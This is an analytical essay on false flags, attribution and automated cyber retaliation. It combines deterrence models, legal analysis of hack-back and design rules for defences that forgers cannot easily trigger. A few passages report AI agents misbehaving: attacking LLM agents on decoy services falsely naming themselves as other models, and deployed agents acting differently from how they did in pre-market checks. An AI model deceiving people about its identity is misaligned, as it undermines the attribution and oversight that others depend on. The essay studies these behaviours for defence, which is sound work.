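| Defender | Cost against the direct attacker | Cost against the exploring attacker |
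|---|---|---|
| None | 2,883 | 10,875 |
| Acts on every alert | 9,525 | 12,157 |
| Learned agent | 13,205 | 14,270 |
| Learned agent, trained with false and missing alerts | 5,812 | 8,597 |
| People | 2,956 | 2,875 |

Against the direct attacker, every automated defender did more harm than it prevented. The scoring gave a lot of weight to keeping machines available, and five people are a small sample, so other networks could give quite different totals. Still, false alarms clearly made the agents perform worse. Without simulated employees, the learned agent's penalty against the same attacker was less than half as large. Training with false and missing alerts made the other learned agent more cautious, which considerably improved its results.

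When the employees were present, the direct attacker also did more damage to two of the three automated defenders. Nyberg and colleagues suggest that the attacker had more time to act while the defenders dealt with false alarms. The researchers did not test alarms that an intruder sets off on purpose.

An early version of the defence had a different flaw. Blocking a machine cut it off from the rest of the network, including the monitoring system that collected its alerts, so the defender received no more alerts from that machine. This was a design error rather than the result of an attack, and Nyberg and colleagues fixed it by letting alerts through the block. In a network with the same flaw, an intruder could make a machine look infected, let the defence isolate it, and then work on it unobserved from a neighbouring machine that the block did not cover.

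## Does automatic retaliation invite false flags?

People who frame someone else for an attack may want to escape punishment or to make the defender hurt the framed party. Either way, they have to predict how the defender will respond to false evidence. An automatic defence makes that easier because it tends to respond to the same evidence in the same way.

### When a strike is worth the risk

Suppose that hitting the true attacker is worth *B* to the defender and hitting an innocent party costs *C*. If the suspect is guilty with probability *p*, the average value of a strike is

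*pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*

If doing nothing is worth zero, striking pays only when

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

In an invented example, *B* is 1 and *C* is 20, so the threshold is 20/21, or 95.2 percent. In one year the defender sees 1,000 attacks that bear a certain party's marks, such as its malware or its servers' addresses. That party carried out 990 of them, and forgers staged the other 10. Since the party was behind 99 percent of these attacks, the defender programs its software to strike whenever the marks appear. Forgers learn of the rule and stage 60 attacks the following year.

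| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine attacks | 990 | 990 |
| Forgeries | 10 | 60 |
| Probability of guilt | 99.0% | 94.3% |
| Gain from hitting the attacker | 990 | 990 |
| Loss from hitting an innocent party | 200 | 1,200 |
| Net value of always striking | +790 | −210 |

The marks look the same in both years, but they became worse evidence once the defender began using them to decide when to strike, because that gave forgers a reason to copy them. The reliability of evidence therefore depends on the policy that uses it, and a reliability figure measured before the policy starts may not hold afterwards.

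Striking stops benefiting the defender overall at the fiftieth forgery, or about one for every 20 genuine attacks. The general threshold is about *B*/*C* forgeries per genuine attack, where *B* is the benefit of a correct strike and *C* is the harm from a mistaken one. The evidence is therefore easiest to spoil when mistaken strikes harm the defender most. A program with a fixed rule would not detect the change. Somebody has to find out which strikes were mistaken, and that can take weeks, as it took to expose the forged header in Olympic Destroyer.

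A defender who did notice could stop striking, but forgers who wanted strikes would then lose interest, the marks would become reliable again, and the defender would be tempted to resume. Striking only some of the time is more stable. Suppose a forgery costs the forger *k* and a strike on the framed party is worth *V* to the forger. Forging pays only if the defender strikes with probability above *k*/*V*. If *k* is 1 and *V* is 10, the defender can strike up to 10 percent of the time without attracting such forgers. If AI agents cut the cost of imitation to 0.1, the limit falls to 1 percent, and genuine attackers with the same marks would have little reason to fear retaliation either. Any risk of getting caught adds to *k*, so tracing forgers helps even when the defender cannot undo the harm.

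### Blaming an attacker who may not be vulnerable

Edwards, Furnas and colleagues derived a similar threshold from a two-player game in *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (2017). A potential attacker decides whether to attack, and the victim then decides whether to blame the attacker, which can mean a public accusation or a counterattack. Blame hurts only a "vulnerable" attacker, for instance one whose computers are open to attack or whose political position is weak. The victim gains *g* by blaming a vulnerable attacker and loses *C* by blaming an invulnerable one. The victim loses *n* by staying silent, for example because its inaction angers the public.

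A victim who doesn't know whether the attacker is vulnerable should assign blame when

*v* > (*C* − *n*) / (*g* + *C*)

where *v* is the victim's estimate of the probability that the attacker is vulnerable. (The paper's conclusion prints a different formula, but this one follows from the payoffs.) If silence costs nothing, the right-hand side is the same as in the simple rule, with *g* in place of *B*.

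The probability on the left measures something different, though. A victim may know exactly who attacked and still stay silent because blame would achieve nothing. Edwards and colleagues give this explanation for Syria's silence after Israel destroyed a nuclear facility that Syria was building. Robert Axelrod, a political scientist who co-wrote the paper, told R&D World that always blaming and retaliating is a mistake because the attacker may not be vulnerable.

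A defender that is penalized for not retaliating needs less certainty to strike. In the invented example, a penalty of 5 for inaction would lower the threshold from 95.2 to 71.4 percent, and the defender would strike even in the year with 60 forgeries. A forger who wants a strike therefore has reason to stage an attack that causes public outrage, which would raise the penalty for inaction.

The game has only one possible attacker, so no player can frame another. Edwards and colleagues discuss outside attackers but don't include them in the model. If a third party attacks and the victim blames the wrong player, that player becomes a victim too and has to decide how to respond. Peace between the two can then break down even though neither wanted to attack the other.

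They also conclude that a victim rarely gains by getting better at attributing attacks, which seems too strong. In their own results, a vulnerable attacker who would lose more from blame than it gains from the attack holds back if it knows the victim is confident enough to blame it. Their warning about unequal abilities is more persuasive. A player who cannot tell who attacked it is likely to become a victim, and may attack pre-emptively because it has little to lose. Improving attribution on only one side can therefore increase the risk of conflict, while improving it on both could reduce that risk.

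### Hiding behind the usual suspect

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) studies a game with several possible attackers. At most one of them gets an opportunity to attack, and only that attacker knows how much the attack would be worth. The defender sees a signal that represents all its evidence and may then strike one or more suspects. It may see an attack when none happened, miss a real one or blame the wrong party. All the possible attackers know how reliable the evidence is.

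The defender's strike rule is the simple one with the costs rescaled so that *B* + *C* = 1. An attacker compares the value of the attack, *x*, with the extra risk of a strike that attacking brings:

*x* > Σ [ P( *s* | attack ) − P( *s* | no attack ) ] × P( strike | *s* )

The sum runs over every signal *s* the defender might see, and *x* is measured against the harm a strike does to the attacker. Suppose a party would be hit 60 percent of the time if it attacked and 50 percent of the time if nobody did. Attacking adds only 10 percentage points to its risk, so strikes after false alarms weaken deterrence as well as harming innocent parties. Forged evidence that keeps arriving regardless of what the framed party does would have much the same effect.

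When there are several suspects, one attacker's behaviour also changes the others' risk of retaliation. Suppose two groups leave the same trace and attack equally often, so each is responsible for half of the attacks. If one starts attacking four times as often as the other, the quieter group's share falls to a fifth. The quieter group then faces less retaliation after its own attacks, so it attacks more too. In *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, the same researchers warned that focusing on China and Russia and retaliating after every attack would embolden other adversaries.

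In a version of the model where one attacker can imitate the others, it most often imitates, all else being equal, the party that is most aggressive or the easiest to detect, identify or copy. An easily identified party makes good cover because evidence against it is usually right, so the defender has less reason to suspect a copy. Besides making hacking groups easier to imitate, published profiles may therefore make them more attractive to frame. Each additional imitation also makes the defender more likely to suspect the imitator when the imitated party's marks appear, which limits how often the tactic is useful.

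Doubt about false flags can also protect the guilty. In 2009, researchers traced a spying network called GhostNet to China but considered whether another state had operated from there to mislead observers. Baliga and colleagues suggest that such doubts help explain why the United States seemed reluctant to retaliate for attacks it traced to China.

In the model by Baliga and colleagues, the imitator only wants to avoid a strike. It gains nothing when the defender hits someone else, so the results have little bearing on a provocateur who wants the defender to hit an innocent party. The two motives can require opposite policies. A defender who promises never to retaliate gives a provocateur nothing to gain but lets every other attacker go unpunished. Baliga and colleagues also show that, in their model, giving the defender a more destructive weapon always improves deterrence. Adding a milder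 one can weaken it, because the defender may be tempted to use it instead of the harsher one. But a more destructive weapon also makes a mistaken strike more valuable to a provocateur, which increases the incentive to forge an attack.

### When better detection weakens deterrence

Baliga and colleagues give an example in which North Korea is the only possible attacker and the United States is the defender. American analysts see suspicious traffic from North Korean servers in 75 percent of cases when there is an attack and 25 percent of cases when there is not. The United States is willing to strike if guilt is at least 50 percent likely. In equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its behaviour alone, North Korea takes 25 percent of its opportunities to attack.

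The analysts then discover a piece of code that only North Korea uses and that they can find in a quarter of the attacks. When suspicious traffic arrives without the code, they have more reason to think it is a false alarm, so the United States strikes only a third of the time instead of two thirds. It always strikes when it finds the code, but that happens too rarely to offset the drop in retaliation, so North Korea now attacks more often, at 33 percent of its opportunities.

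The example assumes that nobody else can plant the code. The makers of Olympic Destroyer copied a mark that seemed just as distinctive. A defender that always retaliated when it found such a mark would have given them a reliable way to provoke a strike.

In another example from the paper, Iran is the defender and Israel and Saudi Arabia are the possible attackers. The countries serve only as illustrations. Iran strikes a suspect only if that suspect is more than 75 percent likely to be guilty. At first, Iran misses a third of Israeli attacks. It then learns to detect them, but they appear to come from Saudi Arabia.

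| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Israeli attacks that Iran misses | 33% | 0% |
| Israeli attacks that look Saudi | 0% | 33% |
| Israel attacks when it can | 80% | 100% |
| Saudi Arabia attacks when it can | 50% | 100% |
| Iran strikes the apparent attacker | Always | Never |

At the old rates of attack, Saudi Arabia would carry out only 38 percent of the attacks that looked Saudi, so Iran stops striking on that evidence. Saudi Arabia then attacks whenever it can. Some of its attacks look Israeli, which lowers the reliability of evidence against Israel from 76 to 62 percent. Iran then has to stop striking on that evidence too, and nothing deters Saudi Arabia or Israel any more.

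Nobody in this example forges anything on purpose, but a false flag would start the same process if it made enough of one party's attacks look like another's. Even without provoking a mistaken strike, it could remove the defender's ability to retaliate against both of them.

Baliga and colleagues also identify improvements that never weaken deterrence in their model. One is reducing false alarms, and detecting more attacks helps whenever the defender can correctly identify who carried them out. They find that a defender can do better to miss an attack than to detect it without enough confidence to strike the real attacker, because the unexplained attack casts doubt on the evidence against everyone else. This applies only to deterrence, since a defender who detects an attack can still repair the damage and close the gap the intruder used.

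### Provoking two others to fight

During the Cold War, strategists worried that a small or new nuclear power might deliberately start a war between the United States and the Soviet Union. They called this catalytic war, because a chemical catalyst sets off a reaction without being changed itself. No such war happened, according to Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, which summarises the work of the security scholar James Johnson.

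Many people considered catalytic nuclear war unworkable, partly because a terrorist group was unlikely to obtain a nuclear weapon. Johnson (2021), in *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*, argued that digital technology has made it more plausible. An instigator now needs only enough evidence to convince somebody who already has a nuclear weapon.

Johnson describes several invented scenarios. In one, which he calls a "double-sided" catalytic attack, a group stages cyberattacks on two nuclear powers so that each attack seems to come from the other power. In another, hired hackers feed a rival state's AI-assisted intelligence system a fake video of generals planning a first strike. He argues that leaders in a crisis might not check the evidence properly, because they would already expect the worst, would have little time, and might trust the software too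 much.

The closest real event in Modern War Institute's article did much less harm. In 2016 a crude fake story on a website claimed that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons. Pakistan's defence minister responded with a threat on Twitter, reminding Israel that Pakistan was a nuclear power too, but the Israeli defence ministry said the story was false before anyone acted on it. Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Deterrence* (2023) called Johnson's later book, *AI and the Bomb*, the most important recent work on preventing nuclear war. Even so, his case relies mainly on scenarios, and he acknowledges that counter-AI systems or diplomatic contacts might expose a forgery in time.

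The same mechanism could work between two automated defences, though the stakes would be far lower and there might be nobody to interrupt it. A forger frames network X for an attack on network Y, and Y's defence strikes X. X's defence then detects a real attack from Y. If it strikes back, it has identified its attacker correctly, and so has Y's defence when it responds again. Better attribution can prevent only the first strike, because every later one is aimed at a genuine attacker.

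If each strike draws another with probability *r*, one mistaken strike leads on average to a total of

1 / (1 − *r*)

strikes, including the first. That is two strikes if *r* is 0.5 and 20 if *r* is 0.95, so a person who sometimes declines to continue makes a large difference. Baliga and colleagues mention a possibility that points the other way. A party hit by mistake may be unable to tell who hit it and may therefore do nothing, in which case poor attribution would contain the conflict.

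### The case for hitting back quickly

A defender who waits for certainty gives the attacker time to steal more data, reach more machines or hide. Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*, argued that government procedures for answering physical attacks are too slow for cyberattacks. They expected that militaries would be pushed towards always-on systems that act without human approval as the time for decisions shrank, unless a treaty prevented it. The Hugging Face case supports part of this argument, because the intrusion was over before anyone knew whose agents were responsible.

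In Baliga and colleagues' model, attackers strike a defender who never retaliates whenever they have anything to gain. If the defender becomes more willing to retaliate, every attacker attacks less often. The defender does better still if it can commit in advance to retaliating more often than it would want to after an attack. An automated system could make that commitment believable, because nobody would then have to decide whether to carry out the threat.

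But even a committed defender should not strike after every alarm. In one of Baliga and colleagues' examples, a weak signal is equally likely whether or not anyone has attacked, while a strong signal is three times as likely after an attack. Without a commitment, the defender strikes half the time after either signal, and the attacker attacks at every opportunity. The best commitment is to strike 75 percent of the time after the strong signal and never after the weak one. This deters the attacks that the attacker values less, but it still carries out those it values most. Their *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (2019) recommends aggressive retaliation when the origin of an attack is clear and restraint when it is not.

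This advice still works only if the defender can tell clear evidence from a good forgery. The researchers' analysis of commitment doesn't include an imitator, so it doesn't show that a fixed promise to retaliate would work once a provocateur knew which evidence triggered it.

Feldman and colleagues cite Axelrod's earlier finding that tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, effectively encourages cooperation. To use this strategy, a player needs to know what that move was and who made it. Their paper also describes how attackers could overwhelm a defence with false positives while making dangerous activity harder to detect. They compare fast automated combat to martial arts, in which fighters train reflexes because there is no time to think, and try to mislead each other before striking. An opponent who knows what triggers an automated response can provoke it deliberately.

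Most of the benefit of a fast response comes from stopping the attack, which usually doesn't require punishing anyone. Microsoft Defender, for example, can isolate a computer without deciding which group or government is responsible. Retaliation can come later and still deter attackers if they expect it. Lin (2016), in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, argued that deterrence is possible because attackers cannot be sure of staying hidden.

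Suppose that, in the invented example, an investigation would reveal exactly which attacks were forged. In the first year, immediate strikes are worth 0.79 per attack on average, while strikes after an investigation are worth 0.99 minus the loss from the delay. Waiting is therefore better only if that loss is less than 0.20. In the second year, immediate strikes have a negative average value, so the alternative to waiting is to do nothing. Waiting is then worthwhile if the loss from the delay is less than 0.94, almost five times the first-year limit. Real investigations are less certain, which lowers both limits, but a defender who expects forgeries can still justify waiting much longer than one who doesn't.

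The United States came close to acting on a wrong attribution in 1998. According to Baliga and colleagues, the Department of Defense found intruders taking sensitive data from military computers while the country was preparing for possible military action over weapons inspections in Iraq. The attacks came through Abu Dhabi, and investigators at first blamed Iraq. The government sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi before it learned that the culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. The political situation made Iraq a plausible suspect even though no one had framed it, and an immediate counterattack on the apparent source would have hit Abu Dhabi.

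Governments can try to have both speed and certainty by gathering intelligence before an attack happens, but this has its own risks. A study by CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, describes how defences based on machine learning could increase the pressure to spy early. Designers cannot simply patch the weaknesses that let attackers deceive such systems, so a state may break into a rival's networks to learn which deceptions it is preparing. The rival may see that intrusion as preparation for an attack. The study's forecast is openly speculative, but states have long had difficulty telling defensive spying from preparation for a strike.

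## What does the law demand before a defender strikes back?

States may sometimes break into foreign computers to stop an attack. Private companies almost never may, however good their evidence.

### When a state may strike back

Breaking into a server abroad may violate the sovereignty of the country where the server is located, so a state needs a legal justification for doing it. *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and the International Law of Sovereignty and Intervention* (Schmitt, 2020) discusses three such justifications. Schmitt also edited the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), in which an international group of experts explains how existing law applies to cyber operations. The manual is influential but does not bind governments.

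| Justification | What must have happened | Must a state be behind it? | Main limits on the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-defence | An armed attack | Disputed | No more force than it takes to end the attack |
| Countermeasure | A breach of international law that injured the striking state | Yes | No force, no punishment, and harm in proportion to the injury |
| Necessity | Grave and imminent danger to an essential interest | No | No serious harm to another state's essential interests |

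Of the legal grounds for striking back, self-defence permits the most forceful response and is the hardest to invoke, because it requires an armed attack. A cyber operation that causes significant injury or physical damage qualifies, but states disagree about less harmful operations. France said in 2019 that considerable economic damage could be enough. Olympic Destroyer, which erased files and hurt nobody, would probably not qualify.

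Countermeasures are the more realistic option. The International Law Commission (ILC), a United Nations body of legal experts, set out their conditions in articles it completed in 2001. The articles aren't a treaty, but lawyers generally accept them as a statement of customary law. In its commentary, *Countermeasures*, the ILC describes a countermeasure as an otherwise unlawful act that an injured state uses to push the responsible state to stop and to repair the damage. The act must not be a punishment, and its effects should be as reversible as possible. A hack-back that interrupts an attack could qualify, but one launched a month later in revenge could not. Wiping a server fits badly with the preference for reversible measures.

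A countermeasure must also target a state that is actually responsible. In 1998, American investigators first blamed Iraq for intrusions that three teenagers had carried out, and any countermeasure against Iraq would have been unlawful.

Necessity doesn't require the defender to know who the attacker is. A state may even act against a computer in an innocent country if that is the only way to avert the danger, so necessity is the best justification for striking a hijacked host. It would not have excused a strike on the Russian hospital in Snowden's example, because disabling the hospital could seriously harm an essential interest of Russia and, if the address was forged, would protect nobody.

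### How much evidence a state needs

The Tallinn Manual experts held that a state weighing a response must judge the evidence as a reasonable state would in similar circumstances, according to *Attribution*, published by CCDCOE, the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre behind the manual. A court might later require stronger proof. CCDCOE's *Scenario 21* calls the exact standard for countermeasures unsettled, but notes that international tribunals tend to look for "clear and convincing evidence". In practice, this means the striking state has to show that its account is substantially more likely than not.

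The nearest precedent on self-defence is the International Court of Justice's *Oil Platforms* judgment of 2003. The United States had attacked Iranian oil platforms after an American warship struck a mine in the Persian Gulf in 1988. The main evidence against Iran was that other mines found nearby carried serial numbers matching Iranian ones. The court called this "highly suggestive, but not conclusive" and rejected the claim of self-defence. Matching serial numbers show who owned the mines but not who laid them, much as the code in Neuron pointed to the Iranian group that wrote it and not to Turla, which was also using it.

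The reasonableness test mainly rules out careless strikes. A state that struck back on the basis of a source address alone would fail it. A state that found a rival's code, habits and servers in the attack might well pass, even if a forger had planted all of them. In the hypothetical case in *Scenario 21*, the victim's own intelligence services confirm the false attribution. The stricter standard would make forgery harder. Under that standard, one matching file header should not have been enough to justify a strike on Lazarus, but Turla's use of real Iranian tools and servers would have been a much harder case.

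The ILC's articles contain a more promising safeguard. Before taking countermeasures, a state must call on the other state to meet its obligations, announce its decision and offer to negotiate. A framed government would then have a chance to deny the accusation and produce evidence. The same requirement would rule out automatic hack-back, as Schmitt notes.

However, the ILC accepts that some countermeasures are too urgent for notice, and France, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States have rejected a duty to warn where a warning would defeat the countermeasure's purpose or expose secret capabilities. Schmitt gives the example of an attack on critical infrastructure that the victim can stop only by exploiting an unknown flaw in the other state's systems. A warning would let that state fix the flaw. The exception makes sense there, but it removes the accused state's chance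 to object in the urgent situations a forger would want to create.

### Who pays for an honest mistake

A state that takes countermeasures "acts at its peril", according to the ILC's commentary. If it has misjudged the situation, it may be responsible for its own unlawful act. Most of the Tallinn experts agreed that this holds even when the mistake was reasonable. They wanted to limit the number of countermeasures, because each one risks escalation. A minority would have excused an honest and reasonable mistake, arguing that states must be able to defend themselves against hostile operations that fall short of an armed attack.

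For self-defence, by contrast, the experts would excuse a reasonable mistake because failing to answer an armed attack can have extremely serious consequences. In *Oil Platforms*, the court held that the need for force must be judged strictly and objectively, which seems to contradict them. Schmitt describes the law on such mistakes as unsettled, except in a few fields with their own rules, such as human rights law. CCDCOE says that the law of state responsibility recognises no such excuse.

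Schmitt's main argument against excusing a mistaken strike is that the innocent victim would have to bear the damage, because international law requires reparation only for a wrongful act and the excuse would make the strike lawful. He adds that the less control a state keeps over an operation, the more sense it makes for that state to carry the risk. The state also cannot blame the software, because people programmed it and decided to use it.

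That argument is particularly strong when the evidence is forged, because the framed country could not have prevented the strike, while the striker could have waited or chosen a milder response. A state that expects to pay for its errors also has a reason to consider the victim's losses when it sets its threshold for striking. But liability does not deter a forger who wants the two states to fight, and it may not restrain a government that doubts anyone will prove the mistake.

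No international court has ruled on a mistaken cyber counterstrike. The modern commentary comes from a fairly small group, because Schmitt edited the manual and CCDCOE sponsored it. The ILC's position is older and independent of both.

Before a framed country can claim reparation, it also has to show that the strike broke a rule. In 2018 Jeremy Wright, then the British attorney general, said that international law contained no specific rule against violating sovereignty in cyberspace. On his view, the usual starting point is the ban on intervention, which forbids coercing another state in matters it is entitled to decide for itself. Breaching that ban requires intent, and a defender who only wanted to stop an attack may have none. A mistaken but limited hack-back might then break no rule, leaving the framed country with no claim to reparation. Schmitt reported in 2020 that no other state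 had publicly adopted the British position and that several had rejected it.

### What the forger answers for

In *Scenario 21*, state A damages state B's power grid with malware designed to incriminate state C. B retaliates and causes power cuts across C. CCDCOE concludes that A is responsible for the first attack and B for the second, even though A planned for B to make this mistake.

One state can share responsibility for another's unlawful act by knowingly assisting it, by directing and controlling it, or by coercing the other state into it. A did none of these when it tricked B into striking C. B did not know that A was involved, took no orders from it and freely chose to retaliate. CCDCOE also finds that misleading a state into cyber retaliation against the wrong target is not in itself a violation of international law. C can therefore claim only against B. If A staged the attack to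 get C hurt, it is responsible at most for what it did to B, and can be held to account only if someone traces the attack to it.

The law of armed conflict bans a kind of deception called perfidy, which means killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by falsely inviting them to trust in a protection that the law provides. For example, a soldier commits perfidy by pretending to surrender and then shooting the enemy who comes to accept. Related rules forbid fighters to use the uniforms or emblems of neutral countries. Ordinary tricks, such as camouflage and false radio messages, are lawful ruses.

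Maurer (2017), in *When States Pretend to Be Terrorists or Hacktivists in Cyberspace*, pointed out that these rules apply only during armed conflict, and that most offensive cyber operations have taken place outside one. False flags in those operations could therefore count as permissible ruses unless another rule forbids them. He took his closest analogies from naval warfare. During the First World War, the British ship *Baralong* used the flag of the United States, then neutral, before firing on a German submarine. Such a trick may lead the enemy to treat genuine neutral ships as hostile. Maurer saw the same danger online, where retaliation would fall on whoever the attacker pretended to be.

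Despite this gap, the attack itself is still unlawful, because State A violated B's sovereignty whatever name it used. Peacetime law just has no extra penalty for framing someone else. Even in wartime, a false flag that led a defender to wipe a neutral company's servers would usually not be perfidy, because nobody would be killed, injured or captured. Extending the ban to peacetime would at least give the framed country a claim against the forger, though it would first have to identify the forger.

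### Why private defenders may not hack back

In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access someone else's computer without authorisation, and many other countries have similar laws. The American statute has no exception for victims of an attack, even those who identify the attacker correctly, so forged evidence cannot make a company's hack-back legal. If the defender obeys the law, forged evidence is less likely to trigger a strike under a flat ban than under any test that weighs the evidence.

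However, the ban covers only some kinds of strike. A company can normally block traffic at its own firewall, complain to a hosting provider or run software that deletes files from its own machines. The Tor campaign, the poisoned antivirus signatures and the planted database entries all worked by triggering responses like these.

Innocent parties harmed by such responses may have little recourse. In *Zango v. Kaspersky* (2009), a US appeals court held that a federal law protected an antivirus company from a suit by a firm whose software it had blocked. The same court held in *Enigma v. Malwarebytes* (2019) that this protection did not cover blocking a competitor's product for anticompetitive reasons. A printer manufacturer whose clean driver was blocked because of someone else's poisoned samples would therefore have trouble suing the antivirus company. It could sue whoever sent the samples,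 but in the Microsoft case nobody has publicly established who that was.

Tom Graves, a Republican congressman from Georgia, introduced the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act in 2017 and again in 2019 to relax the ban on hacking back, but Congress did not pass it. The bill would have given victims of persistent intrusions a defence to criminal charges if they entered the attacker's computer to gather evidence of who was responsible, disrupt continuing activity against their own network, or study the attacker's methods.

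The bill urged defenders to act only with high confidence in their attribution. Yet one permitted purpose was to establish attribution, so a defender might have had to enter a computer to learn whether it was entitled to. The defence applied to the computer "of the attacker", so, read literally, it would not have protected a company that entered the wrong computer.

Defenders also had to notify an FBI-led task force and wait for an acknowledgement. The notice had to describe the breach, the intended target, the plan for preserving evidence and the steps they would take to avoid damaging intermediary computers, such as hijacked hosts. Waiting would have slowed an automatic response, but the acknowledgement only confirmed that the FBI had the notice. The FBI didn't have to check the evidence, so a convincing forgery could have gone undetected.

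The bill was fairly cautious about intermediaries. It withheld the defence from anyone who deliberately destroyed other people's data or went further into an intermediary's computer than attribution required. It also left American victims free to sue for damages. Foreign victims would have had to rely on other law, and a defender who entered a computer abroad could still have been prosecuted there.

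American policy has since moved towards using private companies in offensive work. In its cyber strategy of 6 March 2026, the White House promises to "rapidly adopt and promote agentic AI" for network defence and disruption, according to Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*. In *When AI Agents Attack*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) call the growing private role in government-supported operations a significant departure from earlier doctrine. They warn that contractors may be among the first to use autonomous offensive agents, which would make it harder to tell state operations from commercial experiments.

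But a strategy cannot repeal a criminal statute, so in late 2026 a firm that breaks into a suspected attacker's computer on its own initiative still risks prosecution. A contractor working for an intelligence or law-enforcement agency may be exempt, because the statute excludes those agencies' lawfully authorised activities. If the contractor acts on the government's instructions and hits an innocent country, international law treats the strike as the government's own.

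### How Japan approves a strike

In May 2025 Japan's parliament passed two laws on "active cyber defence" that let public officials, but not private companies, hack back. The laws take effect in stages up to 2027. They allow specially appointed police officers to enter and disable a server used in a cyberattack, including one abroad, when leaving it alone could cause serious harm to people or property. The prime minister can also order the armed forces to take part against highly organised foreign attacks on important systems.

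Before acting, officials normally need approval from an independent oversight commission. For a foreign server, the police must also consult the foreign minister. In an emergency they can act without the commission's approval and notify it afterwards.

The legal test concerns the server's role in the attack, so officials don't have to decide which group or government is behind it. Imitating another group's code and habits therefore helps a forger much less. A hijacked server remains a lawful target, and a forger could still try to make an uninvolved server look like a source of the attack. Through the commission, someone outside the operation can ask whether the evidence shows more than a source address. But a forger who makes the danger look urgent enough may prompt a strike before that happens.

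If officials disable the wrong server, the owner would ordinarily have to turn to Japan's State Redress Act of 1947, which makes the government pay when officials unlawfully cause damage on purpose or through negligence. Foreign owners can use it only if their own country offers Japanese citizens comparable protection. A more convincing forgery makes negligence harder to prove, so the innocent owner is less likely to receive anything.

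The owner's government might bring a claim under international law instead. The expert panel whose advice led to the legislation thought necessity would be easier to invoke in practice than countermeasures. Even where necessity excuses a strike, the ILC's articles leave open whether the striking state should compensate for the damage.

### What European rules say about autonomous defences

Japan's procedure depends on officials who make decisions and can later explain them. Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026) argue that liability rules and AI governance also generally assume that a person observes an incident, considers the options and authorises a response. When software chooses its own response, no person makes that decision, and an injured party may have to look for fault in how somebody designed, configured or supervised the system months earlier.

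The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has no separate category for AI agents and exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, according to Csernatoni and Pawlak. A government's hack-back software could therefore fall entirely outside the Act.

For civilian systems, the closest the Act comes to a rule against forgery is its requirement that high-risk AI withstand outsiders' attempts to manipulate it, including by poisoning its training data or feeding it deceptive inputs. But the Act's preamble says that components used solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components of critical infrastructure, and being such a safety component is one of the main ways a system qualifies as high-risk. The requirement may therefore not apply to a power company's automated defence, even though it would suit such a system well.

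More broadly, Csernatoni and Pawlak criticise European rules for concentrating on developers and on checks before a product reaches the market. An agent can pass those checks and then behave differently when it encounters new tools or hostile text. They want the organisations that deploy agents to log their actions, limit what they can do and suspend them if their behaviour changes. The paper is mainly about attackers' agents and hijacked office assistants, and it doesn't propose a standard of proof for a counterstrike. Still, a log of the software's inputs and actions would help an innocent owner prove a mistaken strike and help investigators recognise the forgery that caused it.

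## Which targeting rules resist manipulation?

Most legal duties apply only after a mistaken strike. A defender can prevent some of these strikes by deciding in advance what evidence its software may act on and what actions that software may take. These rules have to withstand at least four tricks: forging a source address, working from a hijacked host, planting content that the defence misreads, and imitating a known group.

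Researchers have tested several kinds of decoy against attacking agents. No known experiment has tested the other rules against a forger who knows them, so support for those rules comes mostly from reasoning and the incidents already described.

### Evidence that is costly to forge

Defensive systems can be designed not to act on evidence that anyone can copy. For network traffic, this means requiring a completed connection before acting, which would have spared the banks and the Tor relays. For attributing attacks to hacking groups, it means giving little weight to a group's published habits and more to things it keeps private, such as its own servers. Turla broke into the Iranian group's computers and gained access to those too, so this rule makes forgery harder but not impossible.

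In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built decoy services that make visitors name their language model and write short texts before receiving the credentials they want. About a third of runs included at least one false name, although nobody had told the agents to hide. On one decoy, 13 of the 15 models at some point claimed to be Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a retired Anthropic model. A defence that relied on the first name given would have identified the right model in only 76 percent of runs.

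Writing style was harder to disguise, and agents ordered to give a false name still wrote in a recognisable way. The full system discarded well-known false names and compared writing styles when no credible name remained. It identified the model in 90 to 92 percent of runs on two of the decoys.

A model's style is hard to fake, but a forger who wants to pass for a group known to use that model can run it too. Matching an attack to a style identifies only the attacker's software, which many other people may use, so a match cannot justify a strike on anyone in particular.

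### When a second source helps

A second source of evidence can make up for a weak first one. In the invented example used earlier, a party's marks appeared on 990 genuine attacks and 60 forgeries, so the party was guilty in 94.3 percent of cases, but a strike was worthwhile only at 95.2 percent. The defender could reach that threshold by adding a second test that 95 percent of genuine attacks pass but only 10 percent of forgeries do.

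| | First test only | Both tests, 10% of forgeries pass the second | Both tests, every forgery passes the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine attacks | 990 | 940.5 | 940.5 |
| Forgeries | 60 | 6 | 60 |
| Probability of guilt | 94.3% | 99.4% | 94.0% |
| Net value of striking | −210 | +820.5 | −259.5 |

If one forgery satisfies both tests, the second gains nothing. Confidence even falls slightly, because the test rejects some genuine attacks and no forgeries. In general, passing the second test multiplies the odds of guilt by

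P( pass second | genuine, passed first ) / P( pass second | forged, passed first )

In the middle column this ratio is 0.95/0.10, or 9.5. The words "passed first" matter because a forger skilled enough to pass one test may be better than average at passing the other. If a third of the forgers have broken into the framed party's servers and can pass both tests, 24 forgeries get through and the probability of guilt is 97.5 percent, which is still enough to justify a strike in this example.

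The second test also makes the evidence harder to spoil. If only 10 percent of forgeries pass it, forgers need about 470 forgeries to make striking a losing policy, up from about 50 without the test.

Two sources count as independent here if the same trick does not deceive both. A file's header and timestamp are not independent, because they come from the same author. Nor are two blocklists that draw on the same honeypot, or antivirus companies that copy one another's verdicts. The stolen credentials that linked OpenAI's agents to the Hugging Face break-in came much closer to providing independent evidence, because each company had its own record of them.

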